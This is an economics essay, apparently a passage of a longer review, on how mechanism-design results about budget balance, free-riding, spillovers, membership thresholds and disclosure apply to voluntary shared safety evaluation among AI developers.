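*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a regulator that moves money between companies without adding or removing any. The regulator can leave every company at least as well off as before only if their total payoff does not fall. Each company must then receive its original payoff plus a share of the total gain, and the shares must add up to one. The charges of 7, 4 and 1 that would satisfy A, B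 and C fit this formula. They leave gains of 3, 2 and 2, so A gets three sevenths of the total gain and B and C get two sevenths each.

Yan and colleagues also found that if the regulator maximises a weighted sum of payoffs and gives one company more weight, it may choose an outcome with a smaller total gain. If that weight is large enough, there may be no gain left to make anybody strictly better off.

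They distinguish their participation condition from the one economists use when information is private. Their formula works only if the regulator knows every company's payoffs.

### What each of the classic results gives up

According to Krishna and Perry, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1977 that no efficient rule can always balance the budget if honesty must be each member's best choice whatever the others report. This holds even if no member is free to leave.

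In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, balanced the budget by requiring only that honesty be best on average. Their rule pays each participant the estimated benefit of its report to the others, averaged over what the others might report. The others fund this payment in equal shares. Their shares don't depend on their own reports, so funding the payment doesn't affect their incentives.

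Suppose A, B and C use this rule with the wide ranges of values, plus fixed side payments that give each an expected gain of 2.5 before it learns its value. The budget balances exactly, and if their values are 10, 6 and 3, they still expect to gain about 2.0, 2.3 and 2.5. But if A learns that its value is 0, it expects to lose 4.5. A would refuse to join at any value below about 7.9, and B would refuse below about 3.1.

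Changing the side payments cannot solve this, because moving money between the developers does not change the total. At a value of 0, A expects −4.5, B expects −1.9 and C expects 0.2. These add up to −6.3, the same shortfall as in the test.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the same problem arises between one buyer and one seller if it is uncertain which of them values the item more. Krishna and Perry's short proof shows how large the deficit is. If an evaluator would run a test for 4 and the test is worth 9 to a developer, the pivotal mechanism pays the evaluator 9 and charges the developer 4 to keep both honest. Somebody else has to cover the shortfall of 5, which equals the entire gain from the deal. So even a private contract for a single audit can fail, because each side has a reason to misstate what the test is worth to it or what it costs to run.

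A scheme can also balance its budget by giving up some welfare. Xi and Xie describe the "second-best" mechanism, which Werner Güth and Martin Hellwig introduced in 1986. It produces as much welfare as possible while keeping participants honest, willing to join and able to cover the cost. With the wide ranges, it would run the programme only if the reported values added up to at least about 19.4, instead of 12. That happens 48% of the time rather than 82.5%. The higher threshold makes each report more likely to decide the outcome, so developers are willing to pay more. On average, this preserves about 82% of the achievable welfare. But the values of A, B and C add up to 19, so the organiser would cancel their programme even though it is worth 7 more than it costs.

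### Larger groups

Adding members can make a bill harder to cover. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) shows that when a decision needs everyone's agreement and the participants' types are independent, the probability that the group makes an efficient decision to go ahead falls to zero as the group grows.

A member will pay only for the chance that its report changes the decision. In a group of n members, that chance is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so the total the organiser can collect grows only in proportion to √n, roughly doubling when membership quadruples.

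Whether this is enough depends on how fast the cost grows with the number of members, n. Xi and Xie explain that Mailath and Postlewaite let the cost rise in proportion to n, whereas Hellwig later kept it fixed and found that large groups could come close to full efficiency. Xi and Xie prove that √n is the boundary between the two cases. If the cost grows more slowly than √n, they can construct rules that approach full efficiency and balance the budget on average, using only the average of each member's possible values. If it grows faster, the probability of going ahead falls to zero.

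How much costs grow with membership depends on what AI developers share. Evaluators need time to test each additional model, so the cost of a shared evaluation programme probably rises almost in proportion to its membership. A database of incident reports costs much the same to run for 100 members as for 50. The result for large groups could matter for the proposed SAFE exchange, which has the backing of over 120 organisations, but it matters less for a handful of leading developers.

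Excluding anyone who doesn't pay removes the temptation to wait for others to fund the scheme, but not the deficit. *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston, 2016) shows that if members' values can be as low as zero, full efficiency remains impossible even when outsiders get none of the benefit.

The proof relies on two conditions and doesn't require calculating expected deficits. First, each participant must have a possible type for which its absence would not change the efficient decision and would leave the others in their worst position, such as a developer with a value of zero. Second, there must, at least sometimes, be more than one way to divide the surplus without giving anybody more than it adds. In the running example, A can receive at most 7, B at most 6 and C at most 3, and the total must be 7, so they could split it 3, 2 and 2 or give everything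 to A. But truthful reporting requires giving everyone the maximum on average, and there isn't enough money for that.

### Signing up before the values are known

If developers sign up at the ex ante stage, the test reduces to E[W] ≥ ΣE[oᵢ], which is as easy to pass as when everyone knows the values. With the wide ranges, A, B and C would all accept the balanced scheme at this stage, because each expects to gain 2.5. Krishna and Perry credit Laffont and Eric Maskin with showing in 1979 that participation is possible under this weaker condition.

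In effect, each developer insures the others. A promises to pay a large share of the cost if the programme turns out to be valuable to it, in return for a promise that others will pay if it doesn't. This works only if A must keep its promise. If the agreement lets members leave after they have built their models, and A discovers that the programme is worth only 5 to it, A expects to lose by staying and so leaves. If the programme collapses without A, the agreement has to make every type willing to stay, and the average deficit of 6.3 returns.

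A right to leave may still be necessary to persuade cautious companies to sign. METR's pilot let companies leave until they approved the use of their non-public information. But this right also prevents members from insuring one another. Companies that already have models might more realistically agree on tests for a generation that nobody has trained yet.

The same conflict arises when members contribute work instead of money. In *Collective Upkeep*, Madsen and Shmaya (2025) model a group that shares a machine and relies on its members to help repair it when it breaks. To maximise total welfare, the organiser asks everyone who can help easily to do so, regardless of how much they use the machine. If members differ, some generally do better by leaving. A safety scheme could have this problem if it relied heavily on a developer with excellent testers but little need for outside tests.

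If the organiser in Madsen and Shmaya's model can see each member's preferences, it can ask less of those who would otherwise leave. If it can't, every member would claim to be about to leave, so the organiser has to give less access to those it asks less of. The best arrangement offers at most two levels of membership, one with full access and full duties and one with less of both, and some members still stay out.

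### Changing what happens without an agreement

All these deficits depend on what a developer gets if it refuses to take part. In *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, Segal and Whinston (2011) found that every type is willing to take part if refusing leads to a lottery that produces each outcome as often as the mechanism would.

A developer that reports honestly does no worse by joining the mechanism than by accepting the default. If it joined but drew its report at random from the same distribution as its true type, it would face the same mixture of outcomes as under the default. Honesty is at least as good as any false report, so it is at least as good as this random one.

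With the wide ranges, the default would be to run the programme at random 82.5% of the time and charge A, B and C the average amounts they would pay under the balanced scheme, which are 6.9, 2.9 and just under 0.1. If A's value is 0, it expects to lose 6.9 under the default but only 4.5 by joining, so it joins, although it would prefer to avoid both.

The result therefore shows that somebody with the authority to impose a moderate default could then leave the developers to agree on something better, but not that developers would volunteer if they were free to walk away. Segal and Whinston also show that a fixed default can replace the lottery under an additional condition, which for an efficient agreement is that total surplus is convex in the decision. This means that a compromise between two decisions never produces more surplus than the two produce on average.

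Their 2016 impossibility result applies to more extreme defaults, such as one where a developer that refuses pays nothing and gets nothing. It also covers some rules that let one party harm another if it pays damages. The two results are compatible because under a moderate default there is generally no type for whom refusing is always efficient. In most shared evaluation today, a developer can decline and keep its money, so the impossibility result is more relevant.

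### Outcomes that nobody foresaw

The discussion so far has assumed that each developer knows everything that might happen, even if it doesn't know what will. But safety testing is valuable partly because it turns up problems that nobody has thought of. Pram and Schipper (2025) study participants who have not conceived of some possibilities in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*. In their example, a builder knows that digging near a railway station may uncover an unexploded wartime bomb. A client who has never thought of this can't ask about it, and the builder may have no reason to mention it.

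In their mechanism, participants first report their values as they understand them. A mediator then tells everyone about every possibility the reports raise, and participants revise their reports. This takes at most three rounds. If one participant is the first to bring up everything the group ends up considering, the others fund a bonus for it. Participants then have no reason to hide their values or what they have thought of.

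Pram and Schipper prove that a version based on the pivotal mechanism never runs a deficit, even if something unforeseen comes up. But some participants may not be willing to join. In one example, a supplier bears a cost of 80 and receives nothing, while the organiser collects 80 from the buyer. As with the flat bill of 4 for each developer, the scheme avoids a deficit by leaving a participant worse off.

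Even if no outcome can directly harm a participant, Pram and Schipper guarantee only that it will not lose in situations it can foresee when it joins. In another example, two participants compete for an item. The first expects to lose to the second and pay nothing. The second then raises a possibility that changes the item's value to both, and the first wins instead. The item is worth 2 to the winner, who pays 1 under the usual rule and another 2 to fund the bonus, and so loses 1.

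A participant that suspects others know of possibilities it has missed may therefore refuse to join. Pram and Schipper leave a formal treatment of this problem to future work, but they compare such commitments to enlisting in an army, where harsh penalties for desertion hold people to a contract whose consequences they could not have anticipated. AI developers have good reason to suspect that they have missed something, since a rival's tests might reveal a type of failure they have never considered.

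Pram and Schipper's solution for procurement is to have the buyer fund the bonuses, so that suppliers never lose by taking part, whatever comes up. In a safety scheme, a government or foundation could take the buyer's role and pay developers for pointing out new kinds of failure, so that the other members don't have to fund the rewards.

### When the public benefits too

An outside contribution is easier to justify if outsiders benefit. Suppose the programme still costs 12 but is worth only half as much to the developers as before: 5 to A, 3 to B and 1.5 to C. Their total benefit is 9.5, which is 2.5 less than the cost. If the public gains 10, total welfare including the public's gain is 7.5, so the programme is worth running.

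Someone else has to cover the shortfall, as when the bill rose to 22, so the programme needs a subsidy of at least 2.5. If everyone knows how much the programme is worth to each developer, 2.5 is enough, because the organiser can charge each developer exactly that amount. A slightly larger subsidy would let the organiser charge each of them slightly less.

The subsidy must be larger when the government doesn't know exactly how much each member values the programme. Suppose it knows only that the programme is worth at least 4 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. The programme is certain to be worth its cost once the public's benefit is included. But the highest fees that members are certain to accept are 4, 2 and 1, which bring in 7, so the subsidy rises to 5. The public still gains, because it pays 5 for a benefit of 10.

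If the developers' values could be as low as zero, the government might use the pivotal mechanism and count the public's 10 when deciding whether to run the programme. With values of 5, 3 and 1.5, the programme would go ahead even if any one developer's value were left out, so no developer would pay anything and the government would have to cover the full 12. Total welfare would still be 7.5, but the developers would gain 9.5 and the public would lose 2, so a government that cared only about the public's net benefit would refuse to pay.

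## Staying out while the others go ahead

A, B and C will join at charges of 7, 4 and 1 only if the programme collapses whenever one of them refuses. If C expects A and B to carry on and publish their findings, it can stay out and get its benefit of 3 without paying, which is more than the 2 it would gain by joining.

The *voluntary-participation condition* is stricter than the usual participation constraint. It holds if each developer does at least as well by joining as by staying out while all the others go ahead. The outside option oᵢ is then the value developer i gets from the others' scheme without joining it.

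### Two agents who would both rather stay out

Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, apply this condition to goods that people can use whether or not they helped to pay for them. In one example, agent 1 has 3 units of money, agent 2 has 4, and each unit of money buys one unit of the good. Agent 1's payoff is its remaining money plus 2 ln y, where y is the amount of the good, and agent 2's is its remaining money plus 3 ln y. To maximise total welfare, the mechanism collects 2 from agent 1 and 3 from agent 2, which buys 5 units. If only one agent joins, it still pays the same amount, 2 for agent 1 or 3 for agent 2, and both agents benefit from what that buys.

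| | Joins | Stays out while the other joins |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 + 2 ln 5 ≈ 4.22 | 3 + 2 ln 3 ≈ 5.20 |
| Agent 2 | 1 + 3 ln 5 ≈ 5.83 | 4 + 3 ln 2 ≈ 6.08 |

The mechanism easily satisfies the usual participation constraint, because having none of the good would be disastrous for both agents. But each agent does better by staying out and letting the other pay for the good.

Whatever the values of β, at least one agent prefers to stay out. An agent whose payoff includes β ln y pays exactly β. The agent with the smallest β pays at most half of the total, so by joining it can at most double y, the amount of the good. Doubling is worth β ln 2 to it, or about 0.69β, which is less than the β it pays. If the group contains two agents of every kind, nobody pays more than half, so nobody wants to join. Saijo and Yamato also study agents who each spend a fixed share of their resources on the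 good. Small groups of such agents sometimes satisfy the condition, but any group fails it once there are enough copies of each agent.

An agent might also expect that if it refuses to join, some of the others will too. The usual constraint assumes that all of them would, while the voluntary-participation condition assumes that none would. Saijo and Yamato work out the cases in between for n identical agents. If the agent's refusal would keep t others out, joining multiplies the amount of the good by n/(n − t − 1). With the payoffs above, joining is worthwhile only if this multiple is at least e, or about 2.72.

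| Size of group | Others who must stay out too before joining pays |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 |
| 10 | 6 of 9 |
| 20 | 12 of 19 |
| 100 | 63 of 99 |

In a group of six, the size of the Frontier Model Forum, a company would join only if it thought its refusal would drive away at least three of the other five. That is hard to believe, because the other companies have their own reasons to take part.

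These results are probably too pessimistic for safety testing. They assume that outsiders get the full benefit and that a smaller group can always buy a little less of the good. But some benefits of a testing programme may go only to members, and the programme may have a minimum cost that the others cannot meet if a particular developer stays out.

### How much can spill over

If A left, B and C would drop the programme because they could not cover the cost, but if only B or only C left, the other two would go ahead.

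Let s be the *spillover rate*, the share of a scheme's benefit that a non-member still receives. If s is 1, staying out is worth 0 to A, 6 to B and 3 to C. Each must gain at least this much to join, which requires a total of 9, but the programme's surplus is only 7. So no split of the cost will make all three willing to join unless an outsider contributes at least 2.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
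| Value of the programme | 10 | 6 | 3 | 19 |
| Would the other two go ahead? | No | Yes | Yes | |
| Value of staying out if s = 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Most it would pay to join if s = 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Value of staying out if s = 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Most it would pay to join if s = 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

At any other spillover rate s, staying out is worth 6s to B and 3s to C. All three can be at least as well off inside only if 9s ≤ 7, so s can be at most about 0.78. This is the budget test for known values, W ≥ Σoᵢ, applied to the outside options that spillovers create. The limit is lower if the organiser has to learn the values from the developers' own reports.

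Near the limit, A has to pay most of the bill. If s is 0.7, B will pay at most 1.8 and C at most 0.9, so A has to pay at least 9.3 for something worth 10 to it. The charges of 7, 4 and 1 would fail once s exceeds one third, because they give B a gain of only 2 and B could then get more by staying out.

Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, gives another example in which an unequal split keeps everyone in. Two agents share a project that costs 6. If each pays 3, each ends up with 12, but either could get 13 by dropping out and using the half-sized project that the other's 3 would buy. If one pays the full 6 and the other nothing, they end up with 9 and 15. The one who pays would get only 8 by dropping out, because no project would remain, so both stay. Healy also proves that in some economies no efficient arrangement keeps everyone in, however the members divide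 the cost.

Lowering a programme's cost can make it harder to keep every developer in. If the cost to A, B and C falls from 12 to 8, the surplus rises from 7 to 11. But B and C can now afford the programme without A, so A also has a reason to stay out. The condition becomes 19s ≤ 11, so the highest spillover rate that keeps all three in falls from about 0.78 to 0.58.

If s is too high for all three to join, the programme can still go ahead with fewer members. With full spillovers and a bill of 12, A could pay 8 and B could pay 4. Neither would leave, because the programme would then stop. C would get its benefit of 3 without paying. *Contributing or free-riding?* proves that, for a broad class of public goods, there is always some contributing group whose members would not leave to free-ride, although such a group usually provides less than the efficient amount. In the example, the total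 surplus is still 7 with C outside, because the programme has a fixed size and C still receives its full benefit. In practice C's absence would matter more, because nobody would have tested C's model.

### What outsiders get from a safety scheme

Developers that stay out can still read published findings. METR's industry-wide report of 2026, for example, was available to developers that had given METR no access. They may also gain public trust, since a customer who hears that the leading models did well in tests may think better of the whole industry. And if testing stops an AI agent from breaking into other companies' systems, it protects members and non-members equally from that agent.

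Members can keep other things to themselves, such as the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards, other attack data, and the test sets that evaluators use. A scheme has good reasons to restrict these anyway, because criminals could reuse the attacks and developers could train their models to pass the tests. Members can also get early warnings, but under the deadlines for confidential and public reports in SAFE's draft, their head start would often be less than a month.

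The benefit of an evaluation that outsiders are least able to share is usually what a developer learns about its own model, as from the private reports in METR's pilot. Suppose 4 of B's 6 comes from such a report and only 2 from material that anyone can read. The spillover rate for B is then one third, and B would be just willing to pay 4. This private benefit probably makes the free-rider problem milder for shared evaluation than for most public goods, at least for developers that want to know their models' faults. In an incident-sharing scheme, most of what a developer learns is about other companies' failures. Outsiders could learn nearly all of it if the scheme published its reports, but the scheme could limit access to companies that submit reports.

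Keeping information from outsiders makes membership more attractive but may harm the public. Suppose the public gains 5 from what the three developers' programme publishes. If the programme publishes everything, A and B pay, C stays out, and total welfare, including the public's gain, is 12. If it publishes nothing, all three join, but total welfare falls to 7. Secrecy is then worthwhile only if testing C's model benefits the public by more than 5. This might be true if C were about to release a dangerous model, but probably not if C were a small company whose models resembled those A and B had already submitted.

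The harm from secrecy also depends on what the scheme withholds. Without access to a shared test set, outsiders are inconvenienced and may have to pay to write their own. Withholding a warning about a flaw that many models share is more serious, because it could leave outsiders' users exposed to an attack that members already know how to stop. A scheme could therefore send urgent warnings to everybody and reserve its tools, detailed analysis and private testing for members.

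### Waiting for somebody else to join

The Coase theorem holds that people reach efficient outcomes if they can bargain freely and enforce their agreements at no cost. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that this overlooks the decision whether to bargain. In their two-stage model, each person first decides independently whether to take part, and those who do then negotiate an agreement that is efficient for them.

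Suppose A, B and C follow these two stages and outsiders get the full benefit. A always joins, since nothing happens without it. B and C each decide without knowing what the other will do. If all three join, they pay 7, 4 and 1. If only two join, they split their joint surplus equally.

| Gains for B and C | C joins | C stays out |
|---|---|---|
| B joins | 2 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| B stays out | 6 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

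B and C would each like the other to join instead. If they could agree on who should join, the programme would certainly run. Otherwise, there is an equilibrium in which each joins with probability one third. B's expected payoff is then 2 and C's is 1, whether they join or stay out. But there is a 44% chance that both stay out and the programme fails, even though A and either one of them would have covered the cost.

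In Dixit and Olson's model, the outcome ranges from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. Hong and Karp (2012) report in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment* that the numerical examples generally show low participation, even though those who take part bargain efficiently. The chance that any one person joins falls as the group grows.

The efficient equilibrium is also fragile. Dixit and Olson found that even very small transaction costs can destroy it. If the spillover rate is right at the limit of seven ninths, the three developers' surplus of 7 only just matches what they would get by staying out. If negotiating then costs each of them 0.1, no division of the surplus will keep all three in. Pecorino and Temimi (2007), in *Public good provision in a repeated game*, reach a related result for companies that lobby for a tariff year after year. Even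 a large group can sustain cooperation when taking part costs nothing, but cooperation breaks down when there is a small fixed cost.

Dixit and Olson also outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. Their argument suggests that compulsion could help at the first stage rather than in the bargaining. For example, a government could require A, B and C to take part in the negotiations and accept the result, but let them decide how to split the bill. They would have a surplus of 7 to divide, and none of them could leave the others to pay. But the scheme would no longer be voluntary, and the government would need good reason to think the programme was worth its cost.

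People may cooperate more than this theory predicts. Hong and Lim tested Dixit and Olson's game in the laboratory (*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, 2016). Participants first chose whether to take part, and those who did then bargained over providing a public good. The outcomes were not fully efficient, but they were more efficient than the theory predicts, and the difference was largest with more players. Letting people talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate on the efficient outcome. This is a reason not to treat a joint statement of good intentions as progress towards a scheme unless the statement also settles who will join.

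### Why stable agreements can be small

Economists who study environmental treaties use a stability test that Claude d'Aspremont and co-authors introduced for cartels in 1983. A group is internally stable if no member wants to leave and externally stable if no outsider wants to join.

Scott Barrett applied this test to a simple treaty model, which Hong and Karp restate. Suppose there are 20 identical countries, and each can cut its pollution at a cost of 3.2. Every cut is worth 1 to each country, including the one that makes it. No country will act alone, because it would pay 3.2 for a benefit of 1. But a group of four will act, because each member's cut is worth 4 to the group.

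Four is also the largest stable membership. If a fifth country joins, it pays 3.2 and gains only 1 from its own cut, since the other four would have acted anyway. If one of the four leaves, the remaining three stop cutting pollution, because a cut is worth only 3 to them, less than the 3.2 it costs. The one that left loses a net benefit of 0.8, so it would rather stay.

The agreement therefore achieves only a fifth of what all 20 countries could achieve together. Cheaper cuts can make it achieve even less. If the cost falls to 1.5, two countries are enough to make cutting pollution worthwhile, so only two join, and the total net benefit across all 20 countries falls from about 67 to 37. Cheaper safety testing could have a similar effect if outsiders got most of the benefit, because each developer could more easily believe that the others would manage without it.

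This result depends on countries somehow settling who will join. Hong and Karp instead let each country join with some probability. For most costs, expected membership is even lower than in Barrett's model. But if the cost is only slightly above 1, a country that joins unnecessarily loses very little, while one whose membership is essential gains nearly 1. Most countries then join, and the free-rider problem almost disappears. So a large enough fall in the cost of testing could help after all, if developers decide independently and each loses only a little by joining when it isn't needed.

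### Requiring a minimum number of members

To counter free-riding, a scheme can be set to start only after enough members have joined. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, could take effect only after enough countries had ratified it, including ones that together produced at least 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

Suppose the contract for the testing programme requires all three developers to join. If they believe that the programme will otherwise be cancelled, staying out is worth nothing to any of them, and they will accept charges of 7, 4 and 1 whatever the spillover rate. But if C refuses, A and B can still gain 4 between them by dropping the clause and going ahead. If B refuses, A and C can still gain 1. B and C can work this out beforehand, so neither has much reason to believe that refusing would cancel the programme. Only A can be sure that the other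 two would not go ahead if it refused.

Hong and Karp note that a minimum membership chosen in advance may commit members to act against their own interests once they know how many have joined. That commitment makes the clause useful, but it also gives members a reason to abandon the clause. The commitment would be more believable if members could change the clause only with the approval of someone who gained nothing from going ahead, such as a foundation that would otherwise withdraw its funding.

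A minimum is easier to enforce if it is the smallest number of members that makes the scheme worthwhile. Members would then lose money by going ahead with fewer, so they would have no reason to break the rule. In *Not It*, McEvoy tested minimums of this kind with groups of ten students. The students had a limited time to join or opt out, and each could see what the others had decided so far. If enough joined, the members had to pay for a benefit that everyone shared; otherwise, nobody paid.

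In theory, players should rush to opt out, leaving the last undecided ones to join. When contributing was cheap and a group needed at least three members, 96% of the 52 trials reached that minimum. When it was expensive and a group needed six, only 62% did. Most first decisions were to join in the cheap version and to opt out in the expensive one. In both versions, groups failed because too many players opted out of an arrangement that would have benefited them all.

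An organiser who cannot enforce a high minimum might ask less of each member. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* (Wakayama and Yamato, 2019) compares efficient mechanisms with a simple collection in which each member gives what it likes. In one two-person example, each person joins the efficient mechanism with probability 0.95 and the collection with probability 0.90. But as the group grows, the collection becomes more attractive. If the good is valuable enough, the collection can give a large group more of it and higher payoffs. A mechanism that would be best if everyone had to take part can therefore do worse than a simple collection when members are free to stay out.

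In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) found that few players in a laboratory experiment joined a coalition when members had to contribute the amount that was best for the group. Reducing the required contribution did not attract more members, contrary to what theory predicts. More players joined, and they contributed more, when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on everyone. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that people's willingness to accept such an arrangement depends on how the members reach its terms. An evaluation scheme could try this by having each developer propose the least access it would give evaluators and then adopting the lowest proposal. But a single developer that was very cautious about access could make the tests almost useless, so the scheme would need to set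 a minimum for the proposals.

### Buying access later

Excluding non-members does not remove the temptation to wait if they can pay to join later. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, describe two families on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The best plan is to buy the high-quality cable together and split the surplus of 16, 8 each.

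If the first family refuses to contribute, the second can buy a cable alone and then sell access to the first. If they split the value of access equally, the second family gains 4 from the high-quality cable (24 − 32 + 12) but 5 from the low-quality one (20 − 25 + 10), so it buys the low-quality cable. The first family pays 10 for access worth 20 and gains 10, compared with 8 if it had joined at the start. So each family would rather the other invest first, and whichever does has good reason to invest too little.

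In Ellingsen and Paltseva's more general model, everyone would join if the members could commit to permanently excluding outsiders. But once the members have paid for something, they gain by selling outsiders access to it. How many join at the start therefore depends on how much of the value of access latecomers can expect to keep. With six players and negligible fixed costs, their formula implies that all six join if latecomers keep half of that value, five join if latecomers keep 60%, and only two join if they keep 80%.

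Developers that share a collection of safety tests could face this problem. A company could let its rivals pay to develop the tests, see whether they proved useful, and then buy a licence. The founding members would find it hard to refuse, particularly if regulators or the public wanted more models tested. If they expected this, they might invest less in the tests from the start. Waiting is less of a concern with early warnings, which lose much of their value by the time a latecomer pays.

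The island example also assumes that a family that refuses at first cannot make its own offer before the other buys a cable. Ellingsen and Paltseva acknowledge that this is debatable. Their later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, finds that two parties who can freely contract about what each will do reach an efficient outcome even if taking part is voluntary. With more than two parties, some may still stay out of the negotiations to benefit from what the others agree. Two developers might therefore manage to share an evaluation where six would not.

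### When the scheme hurts those who stay out

So far, staying out has been worth zero or more. But a scheme can leave outsiders worse off than they would be without it, for example if customers start to avoid developers that have not submitted their models. Suppose A, B and C split the bill of 12 equally, and C would lose 2 in sales if it stayed out while A and B went ahead. Joining gives C a net loss of only 1, so it joins, although it would have preferred no scheme.

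Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti studied this kind of pressure in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996). A country may care less about obtaining a weapon than about whether a hostile neighbour obtains it. The seller can therefore collect money even from countries that receive nothing, by threatening each one that if it refuses to pay, the weapon will go to the neighbour it fears most. The seller decides what happens to a country that refuses, so the outside option is no longer fixed. In some cases the seller earns most by collecting these payments and keeping the weapon.

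Pressure like this can lead every developer to join a scheme that is not worth having. Suppose three identical developers can each buy a safety seal for 1. The seal doesn't make any model safer, but customers like it. If two developers have it, each takes sales worth 2 from the third. The third would rather pay 1 than lose 4, so it buys the seal too. Once all three have it, nobody gains any sales, and each is 1 worse off than before the seal existed.

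This arrangement satisfies the voluntary-participation condition, because no developer wants to be the only one without a seal. But it lowers the developers' total welfare by 3. It could still be worthwhile if the seal reflected a real test that helped the public avoid dangerous models, and if that help was worth more than 3 to the public.

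## Joining a shared evaluation when the result may be bad

A developer that refuses a safety test may lose customers, because they will wonder whether it expected a bad result. Economists have studied this effect since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more than their customers about a product's quality.

### Why a refusal can give a developer away

Suppose each developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1. Customers know only that every level is equally common, and each developer earns an amount equal to the safety level customers expect of its model. Developer A's model is at 0.9, B's at 0.7 and C's at 0.15. A free test would reveal a model's exact level to everyone.

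If nobody took the test, customers would expect 0.5 from all three developers, and A and B would do better by taking it. Customers would then conclude that any developer still refusing was below 0.5 and expect only 0.25 from it, so a developer at 0.4 would want to take the test too. Once everyone above 0.25 had taken it, customers would expect 0.125 from the rest, so even C would submit its model. This continues until every developer except the worst has taken the test.

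Economists call this unravelling. The argument comes from Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*. If it held for AI, a voluntary evaluation scheme would need neither a subsidy nor a law. But it holds only if the test is free and customers trust it, which they may not if developers choose their own certifier. Customers also have to pay attention to the results and know that a developer with no results could have got some.

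### When the test costs something

Now let taking part cost k, which covers staff time, leaks and legal risk. Call the cutoff x, so that developers below x stay out. Customers then expect x/2 from a developer that refuses, since that is the average of the group. A developer exactly at the cutoff earns the same either way:

x − k = x/2, so x = 2k.

If k is 0.1, the least safe 20% stay out. C is among them, because it would earn 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 by submitting but 0.1 by refusing.

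Some customers may never look at safety results. If only a share L of them care, and the others pay the same whatever the developer does, the test affects only the part of its income that comes from the attentive ones. The condition becomes

Lx − k = Lx/2, so x = 2k/L.

| Cost of the test | Share of customers who care | Share of developers that stay out | Who submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | Only the very worst | A, B and C |
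| 0.1 | All | 20% | A and B |
| 0.1 | Half | 40% | A and B |
| 0.1 | A quarter | 80% | A |
| 0.1 | A fifth or less | 100% | Nobody |

When only a quarter of customers care, B stays out with C, and attentive customers expect 0.4 from both. Refusing is no longer very embarrassing, because most developers do it, including some fairly safe ones. Unclear test results have a similar effect to inattentive customers, because even people who read them will not change their minds much.

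### Silence with an innocent explanation

Customers may not know whether a developer has any results to publish. A silent developer might never have run the test, or might have run it, perhaps under a government testing agreement, and withheld the results. Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that this doubt stops the unravelling even when publishing costs nothing.

Let p be the probability that a developer has results, and v the safety level that customers expect from a silent one. Developers with results above v publish them and the others keep quiet. The silent group therefore contains developers without results, whose average is 0.5, and developers hiding results below v, whose average is v/2. Weighting the two by their numbers gives

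v = [(1 − p) × ½ + pv × v/2] / [(1 − p) + pv].

The solution is v = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). If three quarters of developers have results (p = 0.75), v is one third. C can then withhold its result of 0.15. Customers can't distinguish it from developers that have no results, so they will expect more than twice its true level.

Organisers can reduce this doubt by publishing the names of everyone they invited and everyone who completed the tests. METR's pilot could not do this, because it let companies leave silently.

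### A refusal changes the outside option

The usual participation constraint compares joining with a fixed outside option. Cramton and Palfrey (1995) pointed out in *Ratifiable Mechanisms* that others learn from a refusal and act on it, so the value of the outside option depends on who they think refuses. C would earn 0.5 outside the scheme if customers drew no conclusions from its absence, but it earns 0.1 once they realise that only the least safe developers stay out.

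Cramton and Palfrey check whether a proposal holds up under such inferences by looking for a group of types that could credibly refuse it. A refusal is credible if, when everyone takes it as proof of belonging to the group, the group's members prefer to refuse and all other types prefer to join. If the test costs 0.1, the developers below 0.2 are such a group. No such group exists when the test is free, because the safer members of any group would do better by taking the test.

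These inferences can also make refusal more attractive. If rivals think that developers who refuse access have valuable secrets, a refusal may suggest a technical lead, and investors might reward it.

Celik and Peters (2011) found in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* that some outcomes are possible only if certain types of participant refuse to join. The pattern of acceptance and refusal reveals information that changes what everyone can expect without an agreement. If the refusers joined, that information would be lost, and some participants would lose their reason to join. Designers usually consider only schemes that everyone accepts, on the assumption that any type that would refuse could join and get the same outcome, so they miss these cases.

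Full membership is therefore not always a good target for safety testing. If all developers signed a vague pledge, customers would expect a level of 0.5 from each. With a test that costs 0.1, a fifth of developers stay out, but customers learn the exact levels of A and B and can tell that C is in the bottom fifth.

### A duty to publish can discourage testing

A government might try to end this guessing by making developers publish every result they have. That works if they already have the results, but it can discourage testing if they are still deciding whether to look for them.

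Suppose developers don't yet know how safe their models are. Testing a model costs 0.1, publishing the result is free, and customers cannot see whether a developer has tested. If customers assumed that nobody had, they would expect 0.5 from a silent developer. A developer could then test in secret, publish a result above 0.5 and withhold one below it. It would earn 0.5 half the time and 0.75 on average the other half, or 0.625 overall. The gain of 0.125 is more than the test costs, so developers would test. Customers would realise this and start to distrust silence, and the unravelling would lead almost everyone to publish.

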